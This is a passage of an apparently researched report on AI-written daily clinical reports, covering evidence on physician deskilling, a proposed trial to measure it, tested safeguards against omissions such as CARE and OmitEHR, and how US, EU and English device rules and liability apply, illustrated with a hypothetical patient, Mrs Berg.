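*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied alternating use for much longer. For three years a Japanese centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 procedures that 53 endoscopists performed with AI and 2,356 similar ones performed without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had developed the software. Over three years endoscopists also learn from ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

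In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that endoscopists in this study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small and that the patients probably differed, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see them. This dispute is about the effect of AI while it is in use. On deskilling, the team says that the existing studies differ too much in length, population and method to support a definite conclusion.

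Together, the three studies make it unlikely that AI routinely causes a large, permanent loss of skill in colonoscopy. They do not show whether physicians who are used to AI search less carefully on days without it.

### Other tests with the software taken away

Experiments outside medicine also find that people try less hard after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, participants who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so these participants had probably become less willing to struggle with a problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results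 do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss.

Lenharo describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system (without AI) for more than a decade, which is closer to how long a hospital might use daily reports than the shorter experiments were. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had stopped doing these tasks themselves, whereas an endoscopist using AI still watches every minute of the video and so keeps practising. A physician who reads only the report is more like the accountants. Neither the accountants nor the participants in the shorter experiments had to read physiological data or write a clinical note, so applying any figure from these studies to the physician would be a guess.

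### Trainees

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way for AI to harm a learner. Never-skilling is harder to detect. A low score among beginners who trained with AI is not enough to show it, because beginners score low anyway. A fair test needs two groups of trainees who were similar at the start and have had the same amount of practice, one with the software and one without. Both groups then have to work without it, ideally for long enough to show whether the slower group catches up.

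*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly this comparison, made in Poland with the same AI product as in the deskilling study. Three endoscopists had trained with the product and three without. The study covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

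This is the opposite of never-skilling, and Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught a habit of careful inspection. But the study had only six endoscopists, who weren't randomly assigned to their training, and having 6,000 patients doesn't make up for so few endoscopists. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists did better than the other three, chance alone would put one group entirely above the other 10% of the time.

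Evidence from radiology suggests the same. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists who trained with AI detected 86–90% of clefts of the lip and palate in four rounds of exams, compared with 77–83% for those who trained conventionally. This result is evidence against never-skilling only if the trainees took the exams without AI.

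Trainees who receive finished answers do worse on later tests. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot got far more practice problems right, but later scored 17% worse on an exam without AI than students who had never used it. A tutor program that made students work through the problems caused no such loss. In a trial with 52 software engineers, which Lenharo also describes, those who had used an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

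A daily clinical report is more like the unrestricted chatbot than the colonoscopy software. The colonoscopy software gives a trainee feedback by drawing a box around a polyp she has just overlooked, on the image she is already studying. With Mrs Berg's report, a trainee could read that the average breathing rate was 18 without ever looking at the curve. The encouraging results from colonoscopy may therefore not apply to trainees who read such reports. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard worries about a difference of this kind between generations of doctors, although she offers it as an opinion.

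### Skills that medicine no longer needs

If physicians lose a skill, they may not need it. The surgeon Nabil Chehade argues this from experience in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. Chehade once worried about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," Chehade recalled thinking, and wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen, so the missing skill mattered much less.

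Chehade gives no figures and refers only to "many" complications, not all of them. A hospital still needs someone who can open an abdomen when keyhole surgery fails. But the example is fair, and most people have lost skills to calculators and satellite navigation without much harm. The argument works when the new system is always available, or when its failures are obvious enough for people to get help in time. Keyhole surgery meets the second condition fairly well, because a surgeon who can't stop a bleed through the instruments knows it and can call a colleague.

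A daily clinical report meets the first condition only as long as the hospital's computers work. Staff would notice an outage, and a ward could prepare for one by keeping a few people in practice at reading the data. An omission is worse because staff may not notice it. If the report leaves out Mrs Berg's forty minutes of fast breathing, her physician has no sign that the curves need reading that morning, and so won't know to call a colleague who reads them well. Physicians can find out that the report has failed only by reading the data, which is the skill the report replaces.

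It could still turn out to be acceptable for physicians to lose the skill of reading source data. In the model of missed events, a physician who relies entirely on the report does better than a skilled physician without it if the report omits fewer than 30% of events. Separate software might also eventually catch the omissions. But a hospital would have to know how much its reports omit before it let physicians lose the skill, and measuring that requires people who can still read the source data.

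### A study that could measure the loss

A randomised trial could test whether daily reports weaken this skill. Physicians on wards with continuous monitoring would agree to work for six months either with or without the reports. The trial would use separate groups rather than the crossover design that Budzyń and colleagues propose, in which everyone tries both conditions in turn, because a physician who lost some skill in the first half would carry the loss into the second.

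Everyone would take a test before the six months and another at the end. Each test would consist of 30 patient-days of raw data, with monitor curves, drug charts and recordings of spoken notes but no report. Twenty would contain one planted event each, such as forty minutes of fast breathing or a remark about an aching shoulder. The other ten would be uneventful, so that a physician who raised the alarm about every patient would get a poor score. With four minutes for each patient, a test would take two hours. The two tests would use different cases, and half of the physicians would take them in the opposite order in case one set was harder. The main result would be a difference between two changes:

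> Skill lost because of the reports = (fall in *d* with reports) − (fall in *d* without reports)

Here *d* is the share of planted events that a physician finds. If it fell from 0.70 to 0.60 with reports and from 0.70 to 0.68 without them, the reports would have lowered it by 8 percentage points.

The trial would not have to be very large. If physicians' true ability varies by about 10 points around the average, which is a guess because nobody has measured it, a trial with about 33 physicians in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point loss. Detecting a 5-point loss would take about 130 in each group. Six months may also be too short for a loss to appear, so a trial that found none should continue for longer before anyone called the reports safe.

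A third test, a month after the reports were withdrawn, would show whether any loss of skill was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect it was in Poland. Researchers could also use access logs to check how often the physicians with reports still opened the data. If only those who stopped opening it got worse, lack of practice would be the likely cause, although the physicians who kept opening it may differ from the others in other ways.

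New trainees could join the same trial in separate groups, assigned at random to work with or without the reports. The groups would then be comparable, so a lower final score among trainees with the reports would be evidence of never-skilling.

Physicians who know they are being tested will try hard, so this test measures their ability better than it measures their everyday effort. To measure effort as well, the hospital could withhold the report on a few random mornings and record how long physicians took to respond to real events, while a second team watched the monitors to keep patients safe. If physicians did well in the test but badly on those mornings, they would still be able to read the data but would have lost the habit of looking at it.

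## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

Hospitals that use AI-written daily clinical reports need to try to protect patients from omissions before a trial of skill loss is done. Some safeguards help the physician check the report, some make her think before she reads it, and others keep her in practice. Most tests so far measure whether software can find errors in a summary. Few measure whether physicians then correct those errors, and none uses a report that combines sensor data with spoken notes.

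### Source links

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that NYU Langone Health in New York linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the clinical note it came from, after a pilot with 100 general medicine admissions. In the pilot, trainee physicians changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The hospital also plans a randomised trial, but it will compare clinicians with and without the whole tool, so it won't show what the links contribute.

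Links should help most when they make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. By that standard, a link that starts the nurse's recording at the right second is useful, but one that opens a four-minute file may not be. Links also can't show what a report left out. In the CORA study, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

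### Flags for omitted content

Omissions are the more common fault in summaries of patient records. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Software can look for omissions by going through the source and asking of each sentence whether it matters and whether the summary covers it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, turned this into a method with a statistical limit on how much it misses:

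1. Labelling. A powerful LLM (GPT-5) goes through a set of old documents. It marks the source sentences that belong in a good summary, using one that a person wrote as a guide, and then marks which of them the AI-written draft covers. An important sentence that the draft doesn't cover counts as a true omission. The LLM also marks any statement in the draft that the source doesn't support.
2. Scoring. A cheaper LLM, which never sees the human summary, grades each sentence five times. If it graded the remark about Mrs Berg's shoulder "essential" (1 point) twice and "relevant" (half a point) three times, the remark's importance score would be 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. A second score shows how likely it is that the draft left the sentence out.
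3. Setting thresholds. The software flags a source sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. The researchers start with the lowest thresholds, which flag everything, and raise them in a fixed order. They stop when they can no longer be 95% confident that the flags miss at most 15% of the true omissions in an average document. Of the settings that passed, they choose the one with the fewest flags.
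4. Use. The clinician sees the draft with red flags on doubtful statements and blue flags on source sentences that may be missing from it.

The limit holds only if new documents resemble the old ones, so each hospital has to repeat the third step with its own records. The limit is also an average, and the flags still missed at least one omission in 56–94% of long documents.

The main cost is the number of flags, as the results for four kinds of clinical text show:

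| Source | Average length (sentences) | Source sentences flagged | Omissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Records behind a discharge summary | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% |

For the longest records, the clinician would have to read about 236 flagged sentences, which is not much better than reading everything. The red flags were more manageable, covering 8–24% of the sentences in a summary and including 83–95% of the hallucinations.

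Three clinicians then tried CARE in 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. They marked important content missing from a summary and edited the text.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician marked or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the higher figure includes omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician did not mark. The clinicians' own marks rose by only 9.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries also found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without flags. So the flags showed clinicians more of the missing facts, but it is unclear whether more of those facts reached the final text. In this study the flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions,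 well below the figure of about 89% in the main test.

CARE's flags did not appear to stop clinicians from looking for other omissions. They found about half of the omissions that CARE missed, the same share as when they worked without flags. But the study's purpose was to find omissions, and the clinicians spent 11 minutes on each document. At that pace, a physician with twenty patients would need almost four hours.

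OmitEHR uses clinicians' past choices to identify important information that an AI-written summary may have left out. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes would appear in the clinician's own summary of the stay. For a new patient, the model ranks every sentence and keeps the top 100. An LLM then checks which of these the AI-written summary doesn't cover, and the system lists those as possible omissions. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

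Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had proposed them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71. When an LLM judged importance instead, the figures were 83 and 17. Every candidate came with an LLM-written explanation, and the study included no false candidates to test whether the clinicians were inclined to agree. The researchers also did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read whole records.

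A model trained on past summaries also learns what clinicians usually leave out. It would probably have ranked the tube size low, though one nurse in Edinburgh wanted BT-Nurse to mention it.

False alarms would take up much of the time that physicians spend on such a list. Of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, 109 were not confirmed by either clinician. Ten candidates for each of twenty patients would make 200 items every morning, which would take about 33 minutes to check at ten seconds each. A hospital could show only the top candidate for each patient, but with that limit OmitEHR did about as well as the LLM it was meant to improve on.

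Both methods compare sentences with sentences, so they could flag the nurse's remark about the shoulder but not forty minutes of fast breathing in a column of numbers. Ordinary code would first have to detect the episode and describe it in words. Neither method could correct the drain volume, because the transcript itself gives fifteen millilitres.

### Deciding before reading

A hospital could keep the report closed until the physician has written her own assessment. She could then compare the two, and might notice if the report left out something she was worried about.

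*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, is the best medical test of whether clinicians should see an AI's opinion before or after working through a case themselves. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and those who worked through the case first scored 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6). The 3.0-point difference in favour of seeing the AI first could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

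Deciding first therefore did not measurably improve accuracy, though overall scores don't measure how often either group followed wrong advice. The physicians in the CORA study also decided first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with AI as a second reader, but they might have improved as much if the AI had read first.

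The software probably shouldn't see what the physician writes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) states in its title that a clinician's input can push a model toward either good or harmful advice. If Mrs Berg's physician wrote "probably dry" and the software used that line, the report might reach the same conclusion only because the physician had written it.

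### Prompts to reflect or confirm

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, such as having to decide before seeing the AI's answer or to give a reason why the AI could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and who may need the prompt most.

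*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which the forcing steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. A physician who has to explain her reasoning twenty times each morning will probably soon type "agree" without thinking.

A lighter version asks the physician to confirm key conclusions, such as "no sign of infection", with a click. At five seconds each, three confirmations for each of twenty patients would take about five minutes. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, found that agreement with the AI rose when overriding it took slightly more effort. A prompt that asks for a reason only when the physician disagrees could therefore increase over-reliance. Making accepting and rejecting equally easy would be safer, although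 a simulation can't establish how real physicians would respond.

There is better evidence for warnings about particular advice. Qazi and colleagues found that traffic-light signals and accuracy figures raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. But that system rated diagnoses, and when a daily report omits something, there is much less for it to rate.

### Reports without a diagnosis

The software could also describe only what happened and leave the causes to the physician. Mrs Berg's report would then end with the rising heart rate and wouldn't mention pain or too little fluid. The report would take no longer to read, and the software's guesses would stay out of the record, where a later summary might repeat them.

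In an essay for TIME, Murali Doraiswamy and Marc Benioff similarly propose that software highlight part of a scan and write "check this region carefully" instead of reporting a bleed. Their proposal is an opinion, and so is the wider case for leaving out the diagnosis, because nobody appears to have compared the same daily report with and without one. The nearest evidence is the 2005 neonatal experiment, in which staff made better choices with purely descriptive texts than with graphs.

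But physicians would lose the correct suggestions along with the wrong ones, and the suggestions helped overall in the simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues. A hospital could keep that benefit by letting physicians ask for suggestions after they have examined the patient.

### Scheduled practice without AI

Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommend periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. Their paper sets out the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position, which a working group reached through discussion. The paper doesn't include a test of AI-off practice or specify how often clinicians should do it.

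The colonoscopy studies offer some indirect, mixed evidence. The Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, so if their detection rate fell because of deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. In Japan, endoscopists who also alternated between working with and without AI showed no decline over three years. An afternoon of practice every few months is much less than either group had.

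Practice might work better with feedback, which an endoscopist who overlooks a growth usually doesn't get. Each morning, a physician could read one randomly chosen patient's raw data and write down what she found before opening the report. Comparing the two would show her any events she had overlooked and show the hospital any she had found that the software left out. At four minutes per patient, this would be one of the less time-consuming safeguards, but nobody has tested it.

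### What hospitals and medical schools do now

Some institutions have introduced rules without waiting for evidence. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to perform a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. For daily reports, a physician would have to show that she could read a night of monitor data. The rule protects against never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place), but it does little against deskilling (losing a skill already learned) unless the hospital tests her again later.

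*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, another US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it. Others are still working out which skills clinicians need to keep. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, described this as part of the job at the conference that Tanner covered in November.

Most proposals for trainees put independent work first. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises a residency programme pilot that led to seven recommended practices, including that trainees master writing notes before using a scribe and then edit every draft. A framework from November for teaching trainees to use scribes begins with the purposes of a note, which are to help the writer think, inform colleagues, meet legal and billing requirements, and explain care to the patient. A trainee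 who understands these purposes can see that a scribe's draft may serve a colleague well without helping the trainee reason. CHEST Physician argues that trainees should write their own list of possible diagnoses and a plan before consulting AI.

Supervisors can also use DEFT-AI ("diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement"), which Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes as a structured way to discuss a trainee's use of AI. The Hospitalist reports a small shift in assessment towards oral exams, handwritten papers and observed patient encounters, where trainees can't secretly use a chatbot.

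These rules are based on expert opinion, with some indirect support from the tutor program in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is unlikely to be enough by itself, since flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course. Weill Cornell is beginning to include such teaching in physician training, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The tech that's shrinking 'pajama time'*.

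### Mrs Berg's report with two safeguards

Suppose Mrs Berg's hospital adds flags to its reports and requires physicians to write their own assessment before reading one. When her physician selects her name on Wednesday morning, the report stays closed until the physician types a line. She writes: "Day 3 after bowel resection. Main worry is a leak. Look for fast heart rate, fast breathing, fever, worse belly." She knows this from the operation alone, and it takes her half a minute.

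The report then opens with the same text as before, but with one sentence marked and two items added at the end:

> Pain: 3 out of 10 in the evening, settled with paracetamol. **[No paracetamol found in drug chart or spoken notes]**
>
> Possibly left out:
>
> Breathing about 27 per minute from 03:20 to 04:00. **[Open curve]**
>
> Night nurse, 06:20: right shoulder has begun to ache, belly tighter than yesterday. **[Play recording]**

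Both added items match her worry about a leak. She plays the recording and hears the nurse say that the drain produced fifty millilitres, but the report lists fifteen. She could not have found that error from the flags alone, but one of them led her to the recording. She goes to examine Mrs Berg's belly before seeing anyone else.

If the software had failed to flag the nurse's remark, the physician's own line would still have prompted her to ask about the belly. But if she had written "probably dry, give fluids", she might have anchored on her own guess, and the report's last line would have seemed to confirm it. She might also have skipped these two flags if most of the flags she saw each day had been trivial.

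Writing a line about each of twenty patients would take a physician ten minutes. Reviewing two flags per patient, at fifteen seconds each, would take another ten, plus the time to follow up the important ones. If the report saves her less than twenty minutes a morning, the safeguards will use up all of that time, and a hospital under pressure may be tempted to switch them off.

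## What the law requires of the report and its reader

No law in the United States, the European Union or England specifically requires the report to flag omissions or the physician to write an assessment before reading it. Legal requirements depend mostly on whether the report counts as a medical device. Device makers have legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents, that makers of other software mostly don't. The three jurisdictions differ on what counts as a device, and all three changed their rules or guidance in 2026.

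### United States: patterns and independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Congress exempted some decision-support software in December 2016 by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption. Software qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet all four conditions:

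1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

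Mrs Berg's report fails the first condition because her sensors' 5,760 readings count as a pattern, which the FDA (2026) defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. Vital signs that staff take at separate encounters generally aren't a pattern by themselves.

The FDA treats cases between these extremes as a continuum and gives examples. Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings is a device, even if it takes the readings from the patient's record. So is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's repeated blood tests. But software can interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and list options for intravenous fluids without being a device, provided it meets the fourth condition. Readings that are close enough together therefore still fall under the first condition after someone types them into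 the record. Mrs Berg's six blood pressure checks, about four hours apart, are a borderline case. Software that only listed them would probably be exempt, but software that inferred a trend from them might not be.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining the software's purpose, inputs, method and validation in plain language, and by identifying missing or corrupted data in the output. A daily clinical report could include source links and a line such as "no readings from the chest patch between 02:10 and 02:40". Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency cites automation bias here, including users' failure to act when the software doesn't prompt them.

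This condition offers less protection against omissions. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that leave out nothing material, but Mrs Berg's software had all the breathing data and still lost the forty minutes by averaging it.

The main change in 2026 is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The agency published this policy on 6 January and a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the changes more than minor and describes the lack of a request for public comment as unusual. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the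 revision is not a fundamental deregulation. The revision makes little difference to Mrs Berg's report because the software analyses continuous signals.

### European Union: device classes and human oversight

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. Rule 11 determines its class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention (class IIb), or death or an irreversible deterioration in health (class III). Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger to the patient. All other software is in class I.

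A missed bowel leak can kill, so a strict regulator could put Mrs Berg's report in class III. An independent body has to assess any product in class IIa or above before the maker can sell it.

If such a device uses AI, it also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group of devices that makers may certify themselves, such as some in class I, can fall outside this category.

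Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

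None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable when it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Omnibus also softened the duty of organisations that make or use AI to train their staff. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

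Article 14 may never fully apply to medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation so that the AI Act would apply to AI devices only to a limited extent. The Omnibus negotiators rejected a similar change, but the Commission's proposal is still pending. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

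The same proposal would change Rule 11 so that software starts in class I and moves to a higher class only if certain exceptions apply, according to RAPS's *MedCon*. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes this change as modest, because almost all medical software would still be in class IIa or above.

### England: when a summary becomes a device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in England, Scotland and Wales. On 29 July it published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on AI scribes and similar products. As in the EU, the maker's intended purpose decides whether a product is a device. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device. Neither is software that drafts a discharge summary from conversations and the patient's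 record, as long as it adds no new clinical information.

A summary becomes a medical device when the maker adds suggested diagnoses or treatments, and a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't change that. Advertising can also make a product a device. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device only because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

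None of the MHRA's nine examples uses continuous sensor data. The closest to Mrs Berg's report, a product that combines a clinician's dictation with test results and suggests diagnoses, is classed as a medical device. The guidance also puts software for monitoring vital processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if changes in heart function or breathing could mean immediate danger.

The Royal College of Physicians has criticised the MHRA's position, noting in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as class I devices to join the NHS supplier list. Few makers seem to have considered their products devices. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI scribes, of which nine claimed class I status and only six could be found with certainty on the MHRA's register.

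NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced the list in January with 19 suppliers, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) had 30 by 8 October. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks whether they have submitted the required evidence but doesn't endorse them. Being listed therefore doesn't prove that a scribe's notes are accurate, and each local NHS organisation has to decide whether a product is good enough.

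Hospitals have duties even when the software is not a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and audit the notes. They should collect their own monitoring data instead of depending on the maker's. Users have to review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. The guidance lists over-reliance and automation bias among the risks hospitals need to reduce.

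### Four versions of one report

Neither the FDA nor the MHRA includes a daily clinical report among its examples. The table below applies the current rules to four simplified versions of Mrs Berg's report, and a regulator could disagree with some of the results.

| Version | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the nurses' spoken notes | Probably not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
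| Summary of typed-in vital signs | Probably exempt if it restates separate checks; probably a device if it analyses closely spaced ones | Depends on the maker's purpose; class IIa or higher if it informs treatment decisions | Not a device if it only restates the record for a clinician to review |
| Analysis of continuous signals | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class IIa or IIb |
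| Report that suggests a diagnosis | Device if it uses continuous signals or supports an urgent decision; otherwise exempt or not a target of enforcement | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class I, or IIa if it gives decisive information for a diagnosis |

The United States and England differ most on diagnoses. In the United States, a company could, without FDA clearance, sell software that suggests possible diagnoses from typed-in symptoms and vital signs, as long as the decision isn't urgent and the physician can review the reasoning. In England, suggesting a diagnosis would be enough to make the software a medical device. The FDA is stricter about closely spaced measurements, for which the MHRA has no comparable rule.

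These boundaries could encourage makers to produce less complete reports. A company could avoid the device rules by leaving out the sensor data that make the report useful and summarising only what nurses type in. If the nurses checked Mrs Berg every four hours, her forty minutes of fast breathing could fall between two checks and never reach the software.

The safeguards from the previous section would also differ in legal status. The flag for fast breathing depends on an analysis of continuous signals, so its software would be a medical device in all three jurisdictions. The flag for the nurse's remark only compares a transcript with a summary. Its software might not be a device in England, because the MHRA lets unregulated products remind clinicians about potentially missing data.

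### Who answers for a signed report

Suppose that Mrs Berg is in an English hospital, her physician signs the original report without opening the data, and nobody recognises the leak until the evening. If her family sues, the NHS trust that runs the hospital may ultimately face the claim. NHS England's guidance describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", with few court decisions. But a trust can't delegate its duty of care to its patients, so it may have to pay if no one else can be shown to be liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance or does not accept full responsibility. The trust could still take legal action against the supplier, which makes their contract important.

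Signing the report makes it harder for the physician to blame the software, but it doesn't make her solely responsible. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to hospital leaders, states that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" what an AI scribe produces before anyone relies on it for patient care. NHS England and the MHRA also expect hospital boards to train staff, monitor risks and consider automation bias. A hospital that gave the physician twenty reports and no time to check them would therefore share the blame, at least morally, though it is uncertain how a court would divide it.

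In the United States, malpractice law varies by state, but the test is generally whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Approval of the software as a device wouldn't settle that. In the EU, national law governs negligence. A new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets patients claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence.

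Whether the tool counts as a medical device also affects who learns about the error. In Britain, the maker of a medical device must report an incident to the MHRA if it led, or might have led, to death or serious harm. The maker of an unregulated summary tool has no such duty under the device rules, so other hospitals are less likely to hear about the omission unless staff report it.

### Whether a duty to review leads to review

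Legal responsibility gives a physician who knows about it a reason to check the report. It also gives the hospital a reason to allow her time to do so, since it may have to pay damages. The physicians in the EMG trial had such a responsibility and corrected the AI's worst mistakes. But physicians in other experiments often accepted wrong advice, and legal responsibility doesn't reduce the time needed to check twenty reports.

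Formal compliance with these duties also doesn't guarantee careful review. The FDA's fourth condition and Article 14 require makers to enable review, but not to show that it happens. In England the duty falls on the user, but her signature shows only that she approved the text, not that she checked for omissions. BMJ Group's *UK regulator issues update on use of technology by doctors* (2026) reports that doctors and patient advocates object to the MHRA's position because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

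The MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. An instruction to review every report is much like a warning, so a hospital should first make omissions easier to find and give physicians time to look for them. If its access logs showed that a physician had signed twenty reports in four minutes, the hospital would know that the instruction wasn't working and could act before a patient was harmed.
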